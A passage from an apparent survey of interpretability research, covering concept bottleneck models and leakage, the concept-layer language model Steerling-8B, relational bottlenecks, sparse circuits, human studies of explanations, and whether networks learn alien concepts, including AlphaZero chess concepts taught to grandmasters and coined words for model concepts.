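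*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models can often detect an injection but make up what was injected. This resembles the invented details in NLA descriptions. Light retraining helps considerably. In one experiment, retrained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that had not been in their training, with no false alarms.

Without such training, self-reports are less accurate than a trained decoder's readings, at least in a small model. When Huang and colleagues injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B, their decoder named the right concept much more often than the model itself did.

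Training can also help models predict their own behaviour. In the experiments on edited prompts, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer questions such as "If the parameters were renamed, would your description change?". The models improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source. But they may have learned this from general knowledge of how language models behave, without any access to their own states. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and more mixed results.

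## Can networks be built around concepts that people can read and correct?

Probes, dictionaries of features and translations into English are all ways to interpret a network after training. Another approach is to choose the concepts first and design the network so that it computes its answers from them. People could then see which concepts led to an answer and correct the ones the network got wrong.

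### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. The first step, $g$, turns an input $x$ into a score for each concept on a fixed list. The second, $f$, works out the answer from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models on 11,788 photographs of 200 species of bird, with labels for 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. For each photograph, the loss is

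$$\mathcal{L} = L_Y(f(g(x)),\, y) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x),\, c_j).$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting the species $y$, and the second penalises errors in the score for each concept $c_j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts, and setting it to zero gives an ordinary network.

Suppose a photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo, but the light makes its bill look yellow. The first step gives "black bill" a score of 0.3, "yellow bill" 0.7 and "white belly" 0.9. For each species, suppose the second step triples the score for its bill colour and adds the score for a white belly. The black-billed cuckoo gets $3 \times 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.8$ and the yellow-billed cuckoo gets $3 \times 0.7 + 0.9 = 3.0$, so the model gives the wrong species a probability of 77%. A birdwatcher who can see that the bill is black changes the two bill scores to 1 and 0. The totals become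 3.9 and 0.9, and the probability of the black-billed cuckoo rises to 95%. Koh and colleagues likewise changed all the attributes for one property together.

They compared two kinds of bottleneck with an ordinary network. The joint model learns both steps together, using the loss above. The independent model learns them separately, training the second step on the true concept labels.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | Birds on switched backgrounds: wrong species | Knee x-rays: error in grades |
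|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | 0.44 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 0.44 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on x-rays, where the models graded arthritis using ten signs that radiologists also use. For the middle column, the researchers gave each species its own type of background in training and then switched the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network can use the background as a shortcut for identifying the species. The background is less useful for predicting a concept such as "black wings", because species with black wings appear against many different backgrounds.

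Corrections helped a lot. On the x-rays, replacing two concept scores with the true values reduced the error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But the true values came from the dataset, not from people using the model, and the bird experiment assumed that experts never misjudge an attribute.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption, so people can correct the model by editing text. Adding one correct concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. The test is optimistic because the added concept was the one ranked highest for the right answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer might add a less useful concept.

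### Leakage

A concept's score can also carry information about other concepts. Suppose the task is to say whether at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. When concept 1 is absent, the network gives it a score of 0.1 if concept 2 is also absent and 0.4 if concept 2 is present. Both scores round to "absent", so the network appears to recognise concept 1 perfectly, but the second step can get the answer from this score alone.

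Researchers call this leakage, and it can make corrections harmful. If a person replaces the 0.4 with 0, the correction is accurate, because the concept is absent. But a second step that relies on the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 will then wrongly answer that neither concept is present.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted score $\hat{c}_i$ and the true label $c_i$ reveal about the answer $y$:

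$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;\, y) - I(c_i;\, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $I$ is the information that two quantities share, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer. In the example, $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true label of concept 1 removes 0.31 bits of that uncertainty, and knowing the leaky score removes all of it, so the leakage is $(0.81 - 0.31)/0.81 \approx 0.62$. A second measure applies the same idea to the information that concept scores contain about one another.

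Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage. On a set of pictures of simple shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both scored 100% on the concepts and on the task. They then replaced all the concept scores with the true values. One model did as well as a second step trained on true concepts, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. Their training differed only in that the worse model's loss gave the concepts a tenth as much weight.

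Leakage also increases when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts a biopsy provides. The model's score for, say, tumour grade may also carry clues about spread, so a doctor who corrects the grade would change those clues too.

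Rounding every score to 0 or 1 and training the two steps separately prevents leakage, but usually lowers accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in a new model that represents how concepts depend on one another. One test shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the model relies on their meaning. An older model that needs no human concept labels showed strong leakage.

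However, a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored close to zero on both of Parisini and colleagues' measures because it predicts the answer from the image rather than the concepts.

### A case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs some leakage to be useful. With only 22 of the bird attributes, a leak-free model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% and recognised the 22 concepts almost as well.

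Unnamed units can make corrections useless, because the second step may rely on them and ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a term to the loss that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big).$$

To reduce this term, the model has to learn to combine a corrected concept with whatever the unnamed units add. After this training, corrections improved the model's accuracy. The model also used the concepts much as the leak-free model did. Of the five units that mattered most for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, close to the 4.5 shared by two leak-free models with different random starting weights. Without the extra term, the model's overlap with the leak-free model fell to 2.0.

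This is a good argument that a leaky model can be correctable, but it is less convincing as a defence of the model's explanations. The difference of 26 percentage points comes from information that nobody has named, so a person reading the 22 scores still can't tell why the model gets many of those birds right. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with the same concepts explains no more and is much less accurate. That is true, but the leak-free model's errors at least show that the list of concepts is incomplete.

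### Language models with a concept layer

People can't write down every concept that a language model needs. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) therefore had ChatGPT propose concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. Another model scored how similar each text was to each concept, and the researchers used these scores as training labels. On Yelp reviews, the resulting classifier was 98.1% accurate, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary one.

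Part of this success comes from a step that uses each review's correct class. The researchers set a concept's label to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a different class. The training labels therefore marked "amazing flavors" as absent from every negative review, including those that praise the food. Without this step, accuracy was 93.1%. The step makes the concept scores better at predicting the class but less accurate as descriptions of the review's content.

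The concepts still had sensible effects. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced", the classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about the price.

Generating text is harder, because almost any concept might matter for the next word. Sun and colleagues added a layer of unnamed units and trained it to contain as little information as possible about the named concepts. Otherwise, the model could generate text without using the named concepts. Activating one of 14 encyclopedia topics produced text on that topic 76% of the time with this training and 21% without it. But these models had only a few named concepts each.

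*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attempt. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters and about 33,700 named concepts. The researchers got the names by using language models to tag millions of documents and then merging the tags. A smaller model labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with the concepts.

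Before Steerling-8B predicts a token, it replaces its final activation $\mathbf{h}$ with a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_i k_i\,\mathbf{K}_i + \sum_j u_j\,\mathbf{U}_j + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

The first part sums the vectors $\mathbf{K}_i$ for the named concepts, each multiplied by its activation $k_i$. The second does the same for unnamed concepts, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the remainder. The score for each token is a weighted sum of the entries in $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$, so it splits exactly into contributions from each concept and from $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. If the vector for "football" adds 2 points to the score for "goal" at an activation of 1, it adds 1.6 points at an activation of 0.8. Because the model computes each activation separately, nobody has to separate superposed features afterwards.

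People can also suppress a concept, but subtracting its vector has side effects. Subtracting the concept of academic and commercial publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the vector had been lowering their scores. Madsen and colleagues therefore reduce only the scores of words that the concept would raise.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, the concept layer reduced performance modestly, and the reduction did not grow with model size. The vectors of the named concepts also matched their labels better as the models grew. The trend is somewhat uncertain because the same concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling-8B, which put the small models at a disadvantage.

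The exact split shows that "football" raised the score of "goal" in the last step, but not how the earlier layers activated "football". One commenter in a forum discussion about *Steerling-8B* worried that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts didn't drive its decisions. The design partly addresses this because every activation directly affects the token scores. But a concept's activation could still carry leaked information, as in the smaller bottleneck models. Madsen and colleagues tried to limit this by often replacing the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training.

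Their measure of how much the concepts contribute also counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a high score doesn't mean that people can read most of the reasons for an output.

### Passing on only relations

A list of named concepts can include "black bill", but "same" and "inside" are relations between things. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, describe networks that force later layers to work with relations by withholding everything else. For items $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the later layers receive only

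$$R_{ij} = \langle \phi(x_i),\, \phi(x_j) \rangle,$$

where $\phi$ turns an item into a vector and the brackets stand for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If identical items give 1 and unrelated ones give 0, then "cup, fog, cup" and "tree, shoe, tree" both become

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The later layers can't learn a shortcut about cups because they receive no information about cups. A rule they learn from one sequence applies automatically to the other.

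Webb and colleagues review three designs. The first, ESBN, keeps information about objects separate from the part that learns the rule, and connects the two only by comparing objects. In a test of rules such as ABA, researchers trained several networks on 5 of 100 objects, and only ESBN generalised well to the other 95. Similar networks with an ordinary memory needed about ten times as much training data for relational tasks.

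The second design, CoRelNet, computes the whole table $R$ at once. The third, the Abstractor, builds the idea into a transformer and uses two vectors for each item, so that it can represent "A is greater than B" differently from "B is greater than A". On a task of sorting objects, it learned faster than an ordinary transformer.

ESBN also learned to count somewhat as children do. In the "give N" task, a child has to hand over a requested number of objects. Children learn the first few numbers slowly, then quickly learn to count larger sets at around five. ESBN showed the same pattern because it learned the general procedure of stopping when the count matches the target. A transformer took about the same time to learn each number.

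These networks are small and are used on tasks where only relations matter. Most everyday reasoning also depends on what the related things are. For example, information about how similar milk and a cup are isn't enough for a network to work out why the cup can hold the milk and not the reverse. Webb and colleagues suggest giving the networks some information about the items, which would make the networks more useful but bring back the risk of shortcuts.

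Large language models learned variables for ABA without a relational bottleneck. Webb and colleagues accept that scale can produce abstraction, but point out that these models need far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. The bottleneck is therefore more persuasive as an explanation of how people learn from so little than as a requirement for building capable models.

### Concepts that one network can send to another

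*A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CATS Net, a network that stores each concept as a code of 20 numbers. One module uses the code to strengthen or weaken signals in a second module, which then outputs yes or no for whether a picture shows the concept. With the code for "apple", the second module detects apples. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the codes.

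For 1,000 categories of photographs, the learned codes gave 86% to 100% accuracy on unseen pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. Guo and colleagues also tested whether one network could teach another by sending it a code. They trained 100 pairs of networks on a smaller collection of pictures. In each pair, the teacher learned 100 categories and the student learned 99 of them. A third network learned to translate the teacher's codes into the student's. When the student received the translated code for the category it had missed, it judged pictures correctly 72.9% of the time, with no change to its weights.

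Codes from human language also worked. Guo and colleagues trained the network with codes based on word vectors for 99 categories, then gave it the word vector for the remaining category, and it averaged 74.7%. This is good evidence that the codes form an organised space in which a new point can have a predictable meaning.

But the networks received features from an image network that researchers had already trained, not raw pictures, so the student may have had all the features it needed to recognise apples and lacked only the instruction to combine them. Similarities between the codes, averaged over 30 networks, also correlated only weakly with two models of human concepts, at 0.14 and 0.29. Although the codes are short, people can't read them directly. Some dimensions roughly correspond to properties such as "food" or "long and thin", but a person has to discover this afterwards, as with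 the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also make a network easier to read without choosing its concepts in advance. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers they had trained with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed every part a model did not need for a particular task and studied the small circuit that remained.

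One task was to end a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it, and a person can follow every step of the circuit that does this. One neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

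Circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The method shows clearly how a simple rule can work inside a transformer. But a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, so building a leading model this way is not feasible. The researchers also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

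### Do the explanations help people?

Most human evaluations of concept models test whether the explanations look right. Crowdworkers gave the concepts in Sun and colleagues' classifiers an average of 4.12 out of 5 for matching the texts that activated them, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 34 concepts in Steerling-8B and asked how well various names fitted. Names written by a language model scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less. So the names are understandable, at least for these 34 concepts, but the ratings don't show whether anyone could use the names to predict or correct the model.

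In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied eight machine learning researchers and engineers who were investigating and trying to correct two faults in an image model. The model misread objects that had misleading words on them, and it assigned lower-status jobs to women than to men. The participants first saw only which autoencoder features had contributed to an answer. They could then turn features up or down and watch the answer change.

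With these controls, all eight participants began to test their hypotheses by intervening. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on whether its explanation sounded plausible. All eight corrected both faults in the examples, even though some had not identified the fault or the feature responsible. Participants warned that a correction might have side effects or fail on other pictures. The study had no control group, and participants always used the controls second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

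Controlled experiments on simpler explanations give more reason for caution. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But they did not make better use of its predictions, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

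Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was right. People working with the system did better than either alone, but explanations added no clear benefit over showing how confident the system was. In both studies, the explanations showed which inputs or words mattered, so the results may not carry over to concepts that people can change. Concept models need the same kind of test, comparing people who see the concepts with people who don't.

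### Design against scale

The main argument against designing networks around readable concepts is that general learning, with enough data and computing power, tends to outperform built-in structure. Koh and colleagues recount that early concept models for recognising faces and animals fell behind networks that learned to go directly from pictures to answers. Language models have since learned many abstractions that nobody specified, and any fixed list of concepts may leave out something the task needs.

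*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should nevertheless treat concepts as a basic design choice, like how a model divides text into tokens. The results support this most strongly where data are scarce and experts already agree on the concepts. On the knee x-rays, a bottleneck model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. A doctor also has reason to accept a slightly less accurate model if correcting one sign reliably improves its diagnosis.

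A strict bottleneck is much less promising for general-purpose models, and developers have mostly turned to looser constraints. For example, training on human similarity judgements changes how a vision model organises its activations without limiting what it can represent. Results from Steerling-8B suggest that a layer of named concepts may reduce performance only slightly even in a fairly large model, although this hasn't been tested at the scale of the leading models. Steerling-8B limits the loss partly by including unnamed concepts, which far outnumber the named ones.

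## What happens when a network's concepts have no human counterpart?

A network built around named concepts can use only the names that people give it, which is partly why Steerling-8B also needed so many unnamed concepts. Some concepts inside a network may lack a name because nobody has ever thought of them. People could learn a great deal from such concepts, but may find them the hardest to recognise. Two predictions from 2019 concern whether such concepts will become more common as networks improve.

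### Two predictions from 2019

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a curve of how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. Hubinger attributed the curve to Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient gives the effect of one input. The curve then falls because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. It rises again as models approach human performance and their concepts become crisper. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, for example. Beyond human performance, the curve falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly alien. Hubinger thought this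 last fall might be avoided if AI systems helped people interpret the models.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was more optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he predicted that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they became more powerful, because they would use features that people also use, such as objects, causes and agents. A network trained on a narrow task can use features that work only for that task, but a system that has to cope with a wide range of situations needs features that work in all of them. Shah's example of a narrow feature was a unit in an image classifier that detects "lemon tennis balls". Grouping lemons with tennis balls may do little harm when sorting photographs, but it would cause mistakes in choosing food.

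The interviewers asked why such a system would stop at human features. Shah replied that it would eventually go past them but would probably reach them first. The two predictions therefore agree about models up to roughly human level, though Shah offered this part mainly as an intuition. Bergal (2019) called the belief unusual in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected in a later review of Hubinger's post that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists can't read those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry. This objection has held up well, since many of the failures of probes and sparse autoencoders involve concepts as ordinary as the first letter of a word or the position of a chess piece. Filan also doubted the evidence from image classifiers.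 Researchers often interpret a unit by generating the picture that activates it most, and a wide enough search produces bizarre, unrecognizable pictures.

In the same discussion, Olah was asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any person. Olah guessed that it must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped that people could understand them with effort. Olah had already learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by studying image classifiers. On this view, the curve falls at the end because the concepts take more effort to learn, not because people can't understand them.

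A single curve may also be too simple. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that everyday concepts such as "dog" or "table" are unlikely to become alien, because the features people already use to pick out dogs may be the best ones available. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. People have replaced most of ancient Greek physics but still have much the same concept of a dog. The essay also predicts new concepts in specialised domains such as games, where an abstraction is useful only to someone with a particular purpose. If this is right, the curve should differ between photographs, chess and mathematics.

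### Vision models that became less like people

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) found that the networks that were most accurate on photographs were not the most human-like. They used data from an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that they thought mattered for recognising the object. For each of 84 networks, they calculated how strongly each pixel affected the network's answer and correlated the resulting ranking of pixels with the human one. They divided the result by the correlation between two groups of people (0.66), so a score of 100% means that a network's ranking matches the human one as closely as the two groups' rankings match each other.

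The network DenseNet121 had the highest agreement score, 38%. Agreement fell among more accurate networks. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an agreement score of only 22%, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. People concentrated on animals' faces and on the parts of objects that make them usable, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings. Half the networks scored no better than a single average map, which mostly marks the centre, applied to every picture.

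*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports a similar reversal in how well networks' activations predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. The best predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

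The pixel rankings could be misleading, since they are only a rough guide to what a network uses, but the comparison with neurons doesn't depend on them. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that a more accurate network isn't necessarily more similar to human vision. They are much weaker evidence for the last part of Olah's curve, because the examples Linsley and colleagues give of what the accurate networks rely on are watermarks and backgrounds. A watermark is a shortcut, not a sophisticated concept that people have yet to grasp, and relying on it fits Shah's explanation that narrow tasks favor features that don't work elsewhere.

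The trade-off is also avoidable. Fel and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the pixels a network relies on and those people rely on. The retrained networks became more accurate and more similar to people. According to Linsley and colleagues, such networks also predict neurons' responses better.

Later results are mixed. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found that similarity to the brain kept rising with accuracy, though more slowly among accurate models. But it classed models as accurate if they scored at least 40%, well below the 70% at which Linsley and colleagues found that the trend reversed. Similarity could therefore still fall among the most accurate models.

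Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, partly on whether they make mistakes on the same pictures as people. The models had to recognise 80 objects from their silhouettes. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen by chance given their accuracy, the consistency of their errors is

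$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a person 80%. By chance, they would both be right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.74. If they actually match on 87% of the pictures, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people. For 30 of those, the model's errors were less consistent with people's errors than people's were with one another's. The other four, all commercial models and led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human level of consistency. So the strongest models don't have to become less like people, at least when only an object's outline is available. But other commercial models were just as accurate and much less human-like, and models that resembled people on silhouettes did not reliably do so when grouping colours or objects. How a model is trained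 seems to affect its resemblance to people more than how strong it is, and neither prediction from 2019 accounts for this.

Shah's prediction also assumes that models with human-like features are easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) suggests that this depends on the kind of similarity. Vision models' features seemed easier to interpret when the models grouped things into the same broad categories as people do. There was no clear relation between ease of interpretation and whether the models relied on the same parts of a picture as people. This evidence is thin, though, as one correlation of 0.14 had a p-value of 0.80, which implies that the researchers compared only a handful of models.

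### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

Chess is a better place to look for useful concepts that people lack, because the best programs play far better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Many of these concepts became readable during the same period of training when its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Networks trained on photographs and text may share our categories because they learn from human records, but that can't explain why AlphaZero shares our chess concepts. Within chess, this is some of the better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

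Olah had hoped that people could also use a network as a "microscope", learning about the world by looking inside it. Filan's review mentions a disappointing test of this in Go. Strong programs had changed how people play, but people had learned from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that people had gained by looking inside a program.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to do this for chess. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in its activations, with few nonzero entries,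 that satisfied

$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}_t^{-} \quad \text{for every move } t,$$

where $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and the rejected continuation. If the chosen plan makes White's pieces more active at every step, for instance, $\mathbf{v}$ may encode activity. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Nobody has to name the concept in advance.

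Many directions found in this way encode familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice:

1. *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help this student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
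2. *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each remaining direction in two ways, from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations for its own games and from those for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the first version was always closer. This removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the original directions passed both filters. The novelty filter is the less convincing one. It shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a grandmaster might know an idea that rarely comes up in games. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is hard to judge without a description of the concept, which their method doesn't provide.

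Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and suggested a move for every puzzle. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles and tried new ones. They never received a name or an explanation for any concept. The table gives the number of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move.

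| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour helps because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly exposed. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. This grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for the concept and two of four at the end.

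Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes one of the failures, which involved playing for space when a pawn behind. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first session but rejected a similar idea in the last because it seemed to let Black keep the extra pawn. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

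The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of results over the 13 concepts implies at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A bigger weakness is that they describe no human control group. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, or the final puzzles may have been easier. For the student network, they included a comparison with random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without a similar comparison for the grandmasters, we can't tell whether they learned anything from the concepts that they would not have learned from a random selection of AlphaZero's best moves.

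The study nevertheless fits Olah's guess that people can learn alien concepts with effort. The concepts seem only mildly alien, though, because they mostly combine familiar ideas, such as provoking a weakness or gaining space, in ways that go against the usual principles. The method also favours such concepts, because it discards any that the student network can't learn from a few examples. It can show that the best players can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but not how many they can't.

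### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters could learn from examples because they already knew so much chess. In most domains, people would need some way to refer to a new concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words, as people do when a concept comes up often enough. They argue that a word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative, which makes it a better unit of explanation than a complete wiring diagram of the network or a summary of its behaviour.

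A new word should also reduce wishful thinking. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That label suggests the model has our concept of sentiment. A made-up word would remind readers that the two concepts only overlap.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for a network's concepts because long descriptions are hard to combine. With a word for "house", people can form "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be very awkward if they had to describe a house each time. Translating activations into plain language instead assumes that existing words are enough, since a long description can express almost anything. Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that scale will close the gap between human and machine concepts, because a system that outperforms people will have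 learned things that people don't know.

In their method, a new word is a new entry in a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word or piece of a word by a vector called an embedding. The researchers add a word $w$ with an embedding $E_w$, put it in prompts such as "Give me a $w$ answer", and supply a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to each prompt $x$. Training then looks for the embedding that minimises the average loss,

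$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. All the model's other weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to stand for what a model counts as a good answer. They had Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, write several answers to each question and score them, then used the highest-scoring answers as preferred responses and the lowest-scoring as rejected ones. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma wrote effusively and gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When asked for "extremely not" good answers, it gave them an average of 3.2, and in one case it refused to provide a tiramisu recipe on the grounds that it might be unsafe. So the new word worked with ordinary grammar, even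 though training had never combined it with "not". The results also showed that Gemma, oddly, often gave refusals its lowest scores.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. The researchers also asked the model what each new word meant. They checked each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. The table shows how far each kind of prompt moved the model from its usual answers toward the training examples, as a share of the total difference between them.

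| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

An early experiment produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word worked better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate and much stronger Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. No person would take "a lack answer" to mean a short one. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

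The description "Lack" shows the limits of this test. It is faithful, in the sense that it has the right effect on the model, but it explains nothing to people. A description can also score well by producing different behavior from what it is meant to describe. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and to add spelling mistakes. This made the model's answers even worse than the training examples, which only had to be incorrect.

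Most of these words also stand for concepts that people already have, so they are better evidence that people can control a model than that people can learn from it. The word "likely" came closer to a machine concept. The researchers trained it on answers that Gemini rated as more probable than its usual ones. Gemma met this standard 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with a handful of examples. A name makes a concept easier to refer to and study, but someone may use the word successfully without knowing why Gemini rates an answer as probable.

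### Proofs that people can check

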